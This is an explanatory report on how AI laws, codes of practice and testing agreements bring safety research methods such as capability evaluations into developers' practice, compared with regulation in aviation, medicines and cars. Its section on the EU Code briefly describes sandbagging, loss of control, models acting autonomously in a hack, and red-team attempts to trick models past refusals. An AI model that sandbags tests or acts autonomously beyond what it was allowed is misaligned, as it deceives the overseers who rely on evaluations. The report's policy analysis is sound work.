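# How regulation, standards and codes of practice bring AI safety research into developers' practice

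## Which rules and standards bear on AI safety methods, and how can they change what developers do?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through their own faults or through misuse. Much of it produces methods, such as tests of what a model can do or ways to monitor a model in use. AI developers first adopted these methods by choice. Since 2023, governments in Europe and the United States have included some of them in laws, codes of practice, official guidance and testing agreements. This section uses *instrument* to mean any of these, or a technical standard.

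Suppose a university team designs a test of whether a language model can break into a company's computer network without human help. The team builds a mock network, gives the model tools and a goal, and counts how many steps of the attack it completes. This is a *capability evaluation*, a test of whether a model can do something dangerous. A *frontier developer*, one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, reads the team's paper a few months before a launch and must decide whether to pay to run the test.

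The test costs more than it first appears to, because engineers must adapt it to the company's own systems and a quick run proves little. A model that fails at first may succeed with better prompts, more tools, more computation or further training. Bringing out the most a model can do is called *elicitation*, and it takes skilled staff and time. A bad result also costs more than a good one, since the company may then have to add safeguards or delay the launch. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described this problem in its own policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report the company's argument that its old rules gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher danger threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause.

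Some developers adopt safety methods even without the threat of a fine. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested new models, could not rule out that they might help someone make a biological weapon, and reported stronger protections. No European or American regulator could yet have fined them for skipping the tests.

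Two kinds of document record such decisions. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. A *model report* records the risk assessment and safeguards for one model, and its public version is usually called a system card. Neither is strong evidence of a developer's daily work. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that evaluation reports leave out details readers need to interpret them. *Uptake* therefore means regular use rather than a mention in a document. The university team's test has achieved it when the developer regularly runs the test, or one derived from it, as part of building, testing or releasing models.

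### The instruments

Eight European and American instruments bear most directly on the developer's choice. Other countries have their own, including China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and South Korea's Basic Act on AI. The table shows the eight as they stood in early December 2026. NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and CAISI is its Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

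| Instrument | Date and status | Legal force | Who it covers | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Law since 2024; duties apply since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Binding, with fines | Providers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties for those that pose systemic risk | For systemic risk: model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity |
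| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") | Published 10 July 2025 | Voluntary, but an accepted way to show compliance with the Act | Signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Detailed measures for meeting the Act's duties |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | First version January 2023 | Voluntary guidance | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | A process for finding, measuring and managing risks |
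| California SB 53 | Governor signed it in September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Binding | Chiefly large frontier developers | A public safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| New York RAISE Act | Governor signed it in December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Binding from that date | Large frontier developers | A public safety framework, incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Governor signed it in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Binding from that date | Large frontier developers and their outside evaluators | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
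| CAISI testing agreements | With Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024; with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI since 2026 | Voluntary | The five companies | Government tests of models before release |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026; first deadlines 31 December 2026 | Voluntary | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, an outside auditor, board review |

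*Systemic risk* is the AI Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. The Act's duties for such models had existed for a year before the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Acting through its AI Office, the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

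The American state laws cover fewer models than the European rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes. It puts the threshold in California and New York at 10²⁶ computing operations in training and yearly revenue of at least $500 million. The European threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ operations, and the AI Office can also designate smaller models. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026 and about fifteen between the two computing thresholds. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers seldom publish how much computing they used to train new models.

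Federal measures are all voluntary so far. An executive order of 2 June 2026, which EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises, followed alarm over an Anthropic model, Mythos, that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House had briefly considered a mandatory review before release, but according to CSIS, the final order set up only a framework through which willing companies can give the government early access. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that the one-page September accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It mentions possible future laws but has no enforcement mechanism.

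### Four kinds of rule

Instruments also differ in what they specify and what they leave to the company. An *outcome-based rule* sets a result and lets the company choose how to reach it. For example, a law might require that a released model give no real help to a person making a biological weapon. A *method-prescriptive rule* specifies the test, technique or control, such as a particular cyberattack evaluation with a set number of attempts before every release. A *process rule*, also called management-based regulation, requires a company to plan and run its own risk management. For example, the AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't list the tests. A *disclosure-only law* requires publication or reporting but sets no safety standard. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework but chooses the thresholds itself.

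Only a method-prescriptive rule could require developers to use the university team's test specifically. Under any of the other kinds of rule, the developer can comply by using a rival test or building its own.

### Five routes from a rule to a developer's practice

The simplest way for a rule to change what developers do is to impose a direct duty. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, and a provider that runs no evaluation risks a fine. But CSIS describes the Act's duties as broadly worded, with no detail on how to comply. The duty therefore creates demand for evaluations without specifying how good they must be.

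A law can fill that gap by setting the duty and referring to a standard that describes how to satisfy it. In Europe the Code fills this role for now, although it is a code of practice and not a technical standard. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance in another way. Companies that don't sign must still show compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Meta is absent from the Commission's list of signatories, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, yet the Act binds both. A voluntary document can therefore lead developers to adopt a method, because following the document is the easiest safe way to comply. If the Code, or guidance under it, described the university team's test as good practice, a cautious compliance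 department might adopt the test without being ordered to.

Supervisors can also influence a company by asking questions. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that those with systemic-risk models were also asked about their additional duties. A company that has to explain in writing how it tested for cyberattacks will be reluctant to answer that it did not, even if no rule specifies a test. The Commission has also prepared to test models itself. In July it adopted procedural rules for evaluating them, including access through APIs, the interfaces by which other software calls a model (Sorainen, 2026). A developer that expects an official test has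 a motive to run a similar one first.

Liability and reputation influence developers more slowly, often starting with disclosure. Once a developer has published what it does, courts, investors and journalists can compare its conduct with what it published. A class action against OpenAI is an early legal example. It concerns the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's models acted autonomously. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plaintiffs cite California's frontier AI law to argue that this autonomy does not excuse the company. A court may reject that argument. The effect of reputation is also uncertain. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's former commitment to pause development meant that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would do more damage to its reputation. When the company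 dropped the commitment in February 2026, some observers lost trust in its other promises. Rivals could respond by keeping their own promises or by making fewer of them.

Developers may also adopt safety methods because buyers or auditors, whose money or signature they need, expect them. CSIS points out that most leading AI companies work with the US government, so they need sound security whatever the statutes require. Auditors may soon matter more. Each signatory of the White House accord has agreed to hire one by 31 December 2026, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies' minimum internal standards for safety controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027. Auditors need something to check against, and a well-known test is easy to ask for. Relying on well-known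 tests can lead to *freezing*, in which a developer keeps using a method because a rule or an auditor expects it, even after better methods exist.

These routes often combine. Companies take the AI Office's questions seriously because they have a legal duty and can be fined, and a company that has followed the Code can answer those questions more easily.

### Copying, spreading and adding

A company's practice can match a law without the law having caused it. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that followed, and describe these frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU rules. Many of the companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a framework, before any of those laws or codes was final. For them, a legal duty to have a framework requires what they already do. CSIS finds that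 the modest American state bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the more demanding ones failed.

A rule that copies what developers already do still has some effect, because it makes the practice harder to abandon. Anthropic could rewrite its pause commitment at will, but a developer covered by SB 53 would break the law if it stopped publishing a framework.

A rule *spreads* a practice when it leads developers that had lagged behind to adopt it. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. A rule requiring such tests would demand much more change from the other four firms than from these three, provided that it covers them and someone enforces it.

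A rule *adds* when it makes even the leading developers do something new, and rules of this kind have met the strongest resistance. The clearest example is a compulsory check by an *external evaluator*, a person or body outside the developer that tests its models or verifies its claims. Early versions of the RAISE Act required this, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. Illinois kept its version. The Code also requires external evaluation, except for models similar to one already judged safe and for providers that cannot find qualified experts. Companies objected that even this went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that the companies should not "grade their own homework".

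One rule can have all of these effects at once. If a law required every frontier developer to run the university team's test and have an outsider repeat it, a company that already ran the test would only have to add the outside repetition, while a company that ran no such tests would have to start from nothing. Telling the effects apart requires evidence of what each developer did before the rule, and even accurate dates may not show whether the rule caused a change. Anthropic introduced regular Risk Reports in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. The reports go beyond system cards by assessing overall risk, and Williams and Freund judge their content broadly consistent with what SB 53 and the Code require. But Anthropic presented them as part of its own revised policy, so the law may have prompted them or the company may have wanted them anyway.

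The people involved overlap as well. Shortly before starting work on the Code, Bengio campaigned for SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of another of the Code's working groups and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that California's governor had commissioned. Mostly the same companies commented on every draft. CSIS calls the result coevolution. Because of it, a close match between a company's framework and a law is weak evidence that either produced the other.

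## How did regulation bring research methods into aviation, cars and medicines?

Aviation, medicines and cars have been regulated for much longer than AI, so the effects of their rules are easier to see. In all three, regulators adopted a method that engineers or researchers had already developed and made it normal practice for companies that might otherwise have skipped it.

### Aviation: measuring how thorough the tests were

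Nobody can test an airliner's software on every possible input. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) write in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that the statistical methods that work for physical parts don't work for software either. Engineers therefore need some other way to decide when they have tested enough. Since 1992 they have relied on DO-178B, a document from the industry body RTCA, and on its 2011 successor, DO-178C. Neither is a law, but following them is the main way to get software approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), much as following the Code is the easiest way to show compliance with the AI Act.

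A safety assessment sorts the software into levels. Level A is for software whose failure could prevent continued safe flight and landing. For this level, DO-178B requires tests that achieve *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), a measure of how thoroughly the tests exercise the program's logic. Engineers write the tests from the software's requirements, then check which parts of the code the tests exercised.

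Suppose a program raises the panels on an aircraft's wings that help it slow down after landing. It does so when "A and (B or C)" is true, where A means that the wheels bear the aircraft's weight, B that the pilot has armed the system, and C that the pilot has selected reverse thrust. Three conditions have eight possible combinations. MC/DC doesn't require all eight, only a demonstration that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough:

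| Test | A | B | C | Outcome | What the test adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true | A starting point |
| 2 | false | true | false | false | Only A differs from test 1, so A matters |
| 3 | true | false | false | false | Only B differs from test 1, so B matters |
| 4 | true | false | true | true | Only C differs from test 3, so C matters |

In general, *n* conditions need at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC and 2ⁿ for every combination. The saving is small here but grows quickly with the number of conditions. Hayhurst and colleagues report that in five airborne systems in 1995, about four in five of some 20,000 logical expressions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. For 36 conditions, MC/DC would need as few as 37 tests, while trying every combination would take about 69 billion, or 22 years at 100 tests a second.

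The previous standard, DO-178A, called for tests of the code's structure but didn't define which kind or how many. MC/DC gave examiners something definite to check. They can review the company's plans, test cases and results, and ask whether the software that measures coverage is reliable. Hayhurst and colleagues, from NASA, Boeing, the FAA and the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, also devised a way to check a coverage claim by hand.

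Full coverage does not prove that a program is correct. Suppose the programmer wrote "exactly one of B and C" where the design called for "B or C". All four tests above would still pass, because the mistake changes the result only when A, B and C are all true. Developers may also be tempted to write extra tests from the code itself to raise the coverage figure. The expected results of such tests come from what the code already does, so the tests cannot reveal a requirement that the programmers forgot. DO-178B therefore gives no credit for them.

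The criterion is also expensive. Hayhurst and Veerhusen report in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that many developers in an industry survey called it difficult and its cost exorbitant. On one software project, it took about 40 percent of all testing time, though it found errors that a weaker criterion would have missed. Its effect on accidents is unknown and hard to isolate, since level A software must meet 66 objectives at once.

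DO-178B also slowed the uptake of *formal methods*, a newer technique that uses mathematical proof to show that a program has some property, for example that it can never divide by zero. DO-178B mentioned formal methods only as an "alternate method". The applicant bore the entire burden of convincing the authority, as *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) points out, and many of the objectives referred explicitly to tests. Brown, Delseny and colleagues describe how a group with members from Airbus, NASA and other organisations drafted guidance to make proof a recognised approach. This became DO-333, a supplement that lets companies replace some tests with proofs. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* dates DO-333 to December 2011, nineteen years after DO-178B.

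Airbus and Dassault have used proofs in this way. But NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* predicted that other companies and their examiners would need more guidance, and NASA paid Boeing and Rockwell Collins to produce worked examples. The old standard had caused a mild form of freezing, because it made testing the safer choice for a company that wanted approval, even though it never banned proof.

### Medicines: from testimonials to controlled trials

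In a controlled trial, researchers compare patients who receive a drug with similar patients who do not. If the trial is randomised, chance decides who receives it. In 1948, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill and colleagues published a famous randomised trial of the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis. According to Junod, in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, Britain could not afford enough of the drug for everyone, which helped to justify choosing patients at random. Even so, one expert estimated in 1951 that 45 percent of clinical trials had no control group.

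Drug companies often had much weaker evidence. Since 1938 they had needed to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. A former FDA chief counsel recalled that a company would hand samples to doctors and collect letters reporting that the patients "all got along fine".

Congress had argued over stronger rules for years when thalidomide, a sleeping pill sold in Europe, turned out to cause severe birth defects. The resulting law, *Public Law 87-781* (1962), required "substantial evidence" that a drug has the effect its maker claims. It defined this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The FDA also had to approve each drug before sale. Previously, an application passed automatically if the agency did not act in time, as Meadows (2006) explains in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*.

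The law named a kind of evidence but left details such as randomisation, placebos and the number of patients to the agency. Junod notes that the industry accepted the phrase without appreciating its importance, while a government lawyer saw at once that it gave officials "all kinds of power". The FDA used that power in rules it issued in 1970. A company could compare its drug with a placebo, another treatment, no treatment or even the records of past patients, but uncontrolled studies no longer counted as evidence that a drug worked.

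The law also applied to drugs already on sale. The FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences, which used thirty panels of experts to assess more than 3,400 drugs that the agency had approved for safety alone (FDA, *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*). By 1984 the FDA had found about 2,225 of the products effective for at least one use, according to figures it gave Congress (FDA Law Blog, *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*). According to Junod, the review removed over 1,000 ineffective drugs and combinations.

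Removing an old drug was much slower than refusing a new one, because the manufacturer could ask for a hearing. The FDA limited the delay by granting hearings only to companies with positive results from at least two clinical studies. By the end of 1971 it had turned down dozens of requests and found no company whose data justified a hearing. Still, it issued one of its final decisions in May 2026. A few cases remain open, and those drugs can stay on sale until their cases are decided.

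New trials also improved. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, recalled that the older studies often had no protocol and almost never had a statistical plan. Later applications increasingly stated in advance what the trial would measure and how the company would analyse it. Other changes contributed too. Funding for American medical and scientific research grew from $161 million in 1950 to over $2.5 billion in 1968, and statisticians gained influence over how doctors ran trials. But companies had had fourteen years between the streptomycin trial and the law to adopt the method, and an expert told Congress before the law passed that adequately controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find". The evidence is fairly strong that the law led companies to adopt the method sooner than they otherwise would have.

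### A heart test with too many false alarms

A later drug rule spread a much cruder method. Between 1997 and 2001, at least four medicines left the market because they could cause torsades de pointes, a rare and sometimes fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. *25 Years of Cardiac Ion Channel QSAR* names them, including the allergy drug terfenadine, and explains that they all blocked hERG, a channel that carries potassium through the membrane of heart cells. Blocking it slows the heart's recovery after each beat, which lengthens a stretch of the electrocardiogram called the QT interval.

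In May 2005 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines, issued two on this danger. S7B called for an animal study and a laboratory test of whether a drug blocks hERG. E14 called for a "thorough QT study" in healthy volunteers for most new drugs that circulate in the body. Researchers measure the QT interval because torsades is too rare to show up reliably in a trial. To pass, a company has to rule out an average lengthening of 10 milliseconds or more. The study also includes a drug known to lengthen the interval slightly. If the researchers can't detect that effect, they can't trust a negative result for the new drug.

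No drug has left the US market because of torsades since the FDA adopted these guidelines, according to Ji, Johannesen and Garnett (2025), in *FDA's insights*. But the tests also raise false alarms. Verapamil, a heart drug, blocks hERG without causing torsades, because its effects on other channels compensate. Lester (2021), in *Update on ICH E14/S7B Cardiac Safety Regulations*, thinks companies may have abandoned some useful drugs too early. The number is unknown because companies rarely find out whether a drug they abandoned would have been safe.

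Regulators revised the guidelines in 2015 to accept a cheaper substitute for the thorough QT study, in which a company uses heart recordings from its early trials to analyse how the QT interval changes with the amount of drug in the blood. In 2022 they revised them again to give more weight to good laboratory and animal results. Ji and colleagues at the FDA examined 424 reports that the agency reviewed between 2016 and 2024. Thorough QT studies fell from 75 percent of the reports in 2016 to 41 percent in 2023, while the substitute rose from 6 to 39 percent. The newer analysis also cut the median number of participants by 35 to 67 percent, depending on the study design.

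Companies still ran 134 of the old studies in 2016 or later, and in 72 percent of these cases they had not asked to use the substitute. Many probably had good reasons. For example, the early trials may not have used high enough doses, which was the most common reason the FDA turned down such requests. But some companies may have preferred a test they knew the agency would accept. In two cases the FDA agreed to the substitute and the company ran the old study anyway.

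### Cars: ratings first, then a mandate

In 2001 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), added a rollover rating to the crash-test ratings it publishes for new cars. It calculated the rating from the distance between a vehicle's left and right wheels and the height of its centre of gravity. Manufacturers responded by building wider sport utility vehicles (SUVs) and adding stability technology, according to NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis FMVSS No. 126 Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2007). But buyers still wanted vehicles that carried more and stood higher off the ground, which offset at least part of the benefit.

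When a car starts to skid, electronic stability control uses a computer to brake individual wheels and keep the car pointing where the driver is steering. BMW offered it on some cars from the 1998 model year. About 10 percent of new American passenger vehicles had it in the 2003 model year and 29 percent in 2006. By then, NHTSA had estimated from crash data that the system reduced single-vehicle crashes by 34 percent for cars and 59 percent for SUVs. The agency proposed a mandate in September 2006 and finalized it the following spring. The rule required manufacturers to fit the system to 55 percent of their vehicles in the 2009 model year, 75 percent in 2010, 95 percent in 2011 and all in 2012.

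Many cars would have had stability control without the rule. In the summer of 2006, manufacturers told NHTSA that they planned to fit it to 71 percent of their 2011 models, so the agency credited the rule only with the remaining 29 percentage points. It expected the rule to save between 1,547 and 2,534 lives a year, a little over a quarter of all the lives that stability control would save.

Even 71 percent may overstate what the market would have done by itself, because Congress had told NHTSA in 2005 to write a rule on rollovers and manufacturers knew one was coming. But Sweden's experience suggests a mandate is not always necessary. Public authorities, insurers and carmakers there began to promote stability control in 2003, and within about four years over 90 percent of new cars had it. The European mandate took effect only in 2014, according to the Dutch road safety institute SWOV. In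 the United States, early systems were concentrated in luxury cars and expensive SUVs, so the mandate probably helped buyers of cheaper vehicles most.

NHTSA's stability control rule combined a description of the required equipment with a driving test. The agency considered using only a test, but thought it almost impossible to design one that cars could pass only with stability control. The vast majority of 2006 systems already met both requirements, so the rule extended leading manufacturers' existing practice to the other manufacturers.

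The effect on safety is unusually well documented. *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control* (Kahane, 2014) compared the last few years of models without stability control to the first few years of the same models with it. In 58 car models, the number of cars in fatal rollovers fell from 353 to 98. Over the same model years, the number in fatal crashes that stability control could hardly have prevented, such as those where another driver was at fault, fell from 1,437 to 986. Relative to these crashes, fatal rollovers fell by about 60 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 49 to 68 percent). For pickups, vans and SUVs, the reduction was 74 percent.

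Kahane found no significant effect of stability control on collisions with pedestrians, which makes sense because most drivers in such collisions have not lost control of the car. In 2011 NHTSA had estimated that stability control cut cars' fatal collisions with fixed objects by 47 percent. Kahane judged this implausibly high and, with more data, estimated 31 percent for a similar group of crashes.

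### The conditions for uptake, and which of them AI meets

These methods came into use under similar conditions: the harm was measurable, there was already evidence for the method, a competent examiner was available, and a regulator could keep a product off the market. Frontier AI partly meets some of these conditions.

Of the three industries, cars had the harm that was easiest to measure. NHTSA could count about 8,800 deaths a year in single-vehicle rollovers and track that number as cars changed. AI regulators can't do this for the most severe harms they worry about, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help. They have to rely on a substitute measure, as drug regulators do with the QT interval. But drug regulators knew of several medicines that had caused torsades, so they could check whether their tests would have identified those medicines. AI regulators have no such set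 of known cases for biological weapons. Cyberattacks are easier to study because real ones leave records.

The evidence behind the methods varied. Crash studies had examined stability control before regulators required it, and controlled trials had already settled medical questions. MC/DC rested mainly on a logical argument about which mistakes the tests could detect. The evidence for capability evaluations is closer to that for MC/DC, as no study like Kahane's yet shows that developers who run them cause less harm. A negative result is also hard to interpret if the elicitation was weak. Evaluators could borrow an idea from the thorough QT study and run each test on a model already known to have the ability in question. If that model also fails, the test is probably at fault.

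A regulator can become competent after it gains authority. In the early 1960s, officials at other government agencies knew more about good clinical trials than the FDA did, according to Junod. The FDA hired outside panels, and its staff learned from reviewing old drugs. It set up a specialist team for QT studies in 2006, a year after the guideline. CAISI and the European Commission could likewise learn by testing models themselves, if they get enough access.

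The biggest difference between frontier AI and aviation or medicines is the regulator's power to refuse approval. The FAA and the FDA can keep a product off the market until they are satisfied with the evidence. NHTSA doesn't approve cars in advance, but it is illegal to sell one that fails a federal standard, and the agency can order a recall. The EU's AI Office has powers most like NHTSA's, since it can act against a model on the market but does not approve models before release. No US federal agency has even that much authority over frontier models in general. An American developer that releases a model after weak tests therefore mainly risks damage to its reputation, a lawsuit or a penalty under state law.

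## Which research methods does the EU code of practice require?

The AI Act sets out developers' duties in broad terms and leaves them to work out how to evaluate a model and manage systemic risk. The Code's Safety and Security chapter gives the details in forty pages, with ten commitments and four appendices.

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with comments from over 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Freshfields' *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates the three earlier drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Nine of the experts were responsible for this chapter, and they said in a statement reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they had written it for only about 5 to 15 providers.

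### Framework, risks and scenarios

If the developer considering the university team's cyberattack test has signed the Code and is training a new model, it needs a safety framework. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires the framework to set out when the developer will run quick tests, which levels of risk it will accept, which safeguards each level requires and who is responsible. The framework must also include an estimate of when the developer's models will reach the next risk level. The developer has to approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release.

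METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has written a template that any company may copy, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). A company that follows it runs quick tests each time the effective computation used in training doubles, after each later phase of training, and before new teams get access to the model.

The company then identifies the risks its model could create. It must always assess four:

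- *CBRN*: the model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents easier or more harmful.
- *Cyber offence*: the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- *Harmful manipulation*: someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

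It must also look for other risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

For each risk, the company does *risk modelling*, the Code's term for writing scenarios and working out the steps by which the harm could happen. For example, a criminal gang with a few competent programmers might use the model to enter a hospital's network, find the patient records and encrypt them for ransom. If such gangs can already buy stolen passwords to get in, the model's help matters more in the later steps, so a useful test would concentrate on those.

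The company also gathers evidence from outside its own tests, such as incident databases, forecasts and interviews with experts. It uses this evidence and its test results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate", so two companies can comply with very different amounts of work.

### The evaluation standards

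The Code lists types of evaluation but no particular test. Its examples include sets of questions, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and *human uplift studies*, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. They also include *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Companies must also do some open-ended testing to look for behaviour that nobody predicted. The developer may use the university team's test or another one, but the evaluations in its full pre-release assessment must meet the standards in the Code's third appendix.

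A test has *internal validity* if its result is accurate for the setting in which the company ran it. Suppose the model takes over the mock network in 6 of 10 attempts. Its true success rate could plausibly be from 26 to 88 percent (95 percent confidence interval). With 60 successes in 100 attempts, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 percent. The signs of internal validity in the Code include using large samples, repeating the test under different conditions and reading what the model did. Companies should also keep the test's answers out of the training data, which requires care if the university team has published them.

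A test has *external validity* if its result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. If a model breaks into a mock network that has no security staff watching for intruders, the result could overstate the danger to a well-defended bank. A company can support a claim of external validity by documenting such differences and testing in varied environments. A test is *reproducible* if other researchers get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A company could show this by having outsiders repeat the test or by securely giving the AI Office what it needs to check the result.

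The Code also sets requirements for elicitation. Testers must at least match the abilities of the people who misuse the model in the company's scenarios. If those people could train the model further, or write software that lets it work unattended for hours, the testers must do so too. They must also give the model the kinds of tools that customers are likely to give it, and reduce the chance of *sandbagging*, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly. A company that includes only amateur attackers in its scenarios makes its task easier, although the Code separately requires it to use at least state-of-the-art techniques.

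Companies must test their safeguards as well as their models. If a company thinks a model is safe to release because it refuses to help with hacking, the testers should try to trick it into helping, or retrain it to stop refusing. The more the release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thorough these tests need to be. The company must also consider how likely the safeguard is to become less effective later.

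The appendix specifies in unusual detail the resources that evaluation teams need. They must have technical skill and knowledge of the risk. Suitable evidence includes a PhD, three years of relevant work, or having designed a widely used evaluation method. Teams must also have enough computing power and engineering help, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Where appropriate, they also get access to the model's internal activity and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before an answer. The Code gives 20 business days as an adequate period for most evaluations, so a company that allowed only a few days before launch would have trouble defending that choice.

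External evaluators must also test the model. They must be financially and operationally independent of the company and have relevant expertise, good information security and the same kind of resources as the internal team. A company can do without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then treat the lack of an outside check as an extra source of uncertainty in its decision.

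The other exception is for a "similarly safe or safer" model, such as a smaller version of one that the company has already assessed. The company compares the new model with a reference model that it knows well. The reference must have completed the full process or have been on the market before the Code's publication, and the company must have no reason to consider its risks unacceptable. The new model qualifies if it has no materially different risk scenario, scores no more than negligibly higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, and has no other known feature that would materially raise the risk. The company judges this separately for each risk. If the reference later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

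A new flagship model will rarely qualify for the exemption, because it usually outperforms its predecessors. But a company could exempt a less capable new model by comparing it to an old one that nobody tested well, because a reference model from before July 2025 needs no model report or external tests. This loophole matters less as companies replace those older models.

After release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days.

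### The release decision, the report and incidents

The company next compares its results with *risk tiers*, levels of risk that it defined in advance. For the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. In METR's example for cyber offence, a model reaches the tier if it can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would need security that stops most attackers from stealing it. Before releasing it, the company would have to verify the identity of customers who want to use its advanced hacking abilities. METR points out that the Code does not prescribe this threshold or these safeguards.

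The Code also requires a safety margin. For example, if a model can solve six-hour challenges and the testers suspect that it could solve eight-hour ones with a better effort on their part, the company should probably treat the model as having reached the tier. A company that finds a risk unacceptable may not proceed until it has added safeguards and assessed the model again.

The Code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the Code during drafting, contrasts this with aviation, where the FAA accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No regulator has set a comparable figure for frontier AI.

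Companies also choose most of their safeguards, which must be appropriate and robust against people who try to defeat them. The Code suggests filtering training data, monitoring what users ask and what the model answers, or widening access gradually. The security rules are more specific. An appendix lists measures, including multi-factor authentication and 256-bit encryption, to protect a model's *parameters* (the numbers that training produces). A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. A model needs none of this security if it is less capable than another model whose parameters anyone can download.

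The company must give the AI Office a model report by the time it releases the model. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. In the report, the company must explain why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. It must also describe each relevant evaluation, including how testers elicited the model's capabilities, and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs so that officials can see more than a score. The company generally has to update the report on its most capable models every six months.

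The public sees much less, because companies must publish summaries only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and similarly safe or safer models are exempt. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks this significantly reduces public scrutiny (CSET, 2025).

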